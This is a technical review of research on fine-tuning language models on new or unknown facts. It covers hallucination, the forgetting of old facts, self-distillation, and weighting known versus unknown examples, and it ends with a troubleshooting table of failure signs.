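Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how often PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could answer them before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. The table gives its accuracy on new questions after training on one group of facts at a time:

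| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 epochs | Questions it had reliably answered before, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| sometimes known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had once reliably answered. A simple formula described accuracy across the mixtures and epochs well:

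accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (learned known facts) − 8.3 × (learned unknown facts)

Both terms in brackets are fractions of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.4% when the model learns all of it and 40.6% when it learns only the known half. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave the best results, which suggests that extra weight may be more useful on these facts than on completely unknown ones.

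In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

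The researchers then taught the model invented places and the countries they were in. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. A million new facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4, so the number of facts cannot be the whole explanation. Limited memory is also an unlikely cause here. With about 200 countries to choose from, a million answers need at most 8 million bits, and a model of this size could hold 3 billion at 2 bits per parameter.

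Kaplan and colleagues explain the forgetting with a simple model of memory, in which a training step on a new fact disturbs an old one by

learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap between the two subjects

The overlap measures how similarly the network represents the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. A token weight of 4 would quadruple the disturbance from one step, but the model would need fewer steps to learn the fact, so the total damage might hardly change. Extra weight seems most likely to do harm when it makes the model learn facts that it would not otherwise have learned before training stopped.

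The researchers limited the damage to old facts by penalizing the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This self-distillation reduced the drop on held-out facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned only 1% of the new ones. A test of heavier fact weights could include a version with the self-distillation penalty.

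*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tests weights directly, though on whole examples instead of single tokens. Llama 3.2-3B answered each training question five times, and the share of correct answers became its knowledge score. The main method gives fully known examples a weight of 1 and unknown ones a weight of 1/6, and adds the "I don't know" marker to the unknown ones. The study also tried equal weights and the reverse scheme. The needless refusal rates were:

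| Examples with more weight | General questions | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| known | 11.4% | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| none (equal weights) | 22.3% | 41.8% | 8.0% |
| unknown | 25.5% | 45.9% | 11.1% |

More weight on unknown examples made the model express doubt about more correct answers. But the marker appeared only in those examples, so its weight rose with theirs, and a heavier weight on a token makes a model produce it more often. The table is therefore weak evidence on whether the unknown facts themselves did harm. In a version without the marker, which gives cleaner evidence, lower weights on poorly known examples raised average accuracy from 38.0% to 39.2% for Llama and from 39.8% to 41.2% for a Qwen model. These gains are small, and the study does not report the reverse scheme without the marker.

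*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to single tokens. It removes badly predicted tokens from the loss to protect abilities outside the target task. Those tokens would include many facts the model doesn't know.

Experiments with CaMeLS and Train-Attention seem to contradict this, because models trained with most of the weight on useful tokens forgot less than models trained with equal weights. The training text may explain the difference. Most tokens in a news article have nothing to do with the fact being taught, and removing them from the loss also removes updates that could disturb old knowledge. In a set of questions with short answers, the answer is already almost the entire target, so there is little else to remove.

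Extra weight on unknown facts could therefore backfire in fine-tuning, especially over many epochs. The argument is weaker for pretraining, where a model starts with no knowledge and common facts keep reappearing in the text, which probably helps preserve them.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| The facts model leads early in training but not at the end | It learned the same facts sooner | Compare finished runs |
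| The loss on facts falls but recall does not rise | The model learned the wording, or when writers give a name | Ask about the facts in new words |
| Recall also rises for people who are not in the training text | The model learned which answers are common | Subtract this gain from the total |
| Recall and false claims both rise | The model names people and dates more often | Compare how often both models give a name in the same places |
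| False claims fall, but so do true ones | The model says less | Make it answer every question |
| Mean loss rises while answers stay correct | A few very hard tokens, or an unfamiliar question format | Read the examples with the highest loss |
| Old facts get worse as the model learns new ones | Interference between similar names | Stop earlier or add self-distillation |
| The model doubts answers that are correct | Too much weight on examples with "I don't know" | Weight the marker separately from the answer |
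| The model is very confident and its answers vary little | The weights follow the model's own changing probabilities | Take the weights from a frozen copy |
| Grammar gets worse or the text repeats itself | Too little weight on ordinary words | Raise the lowest weight |
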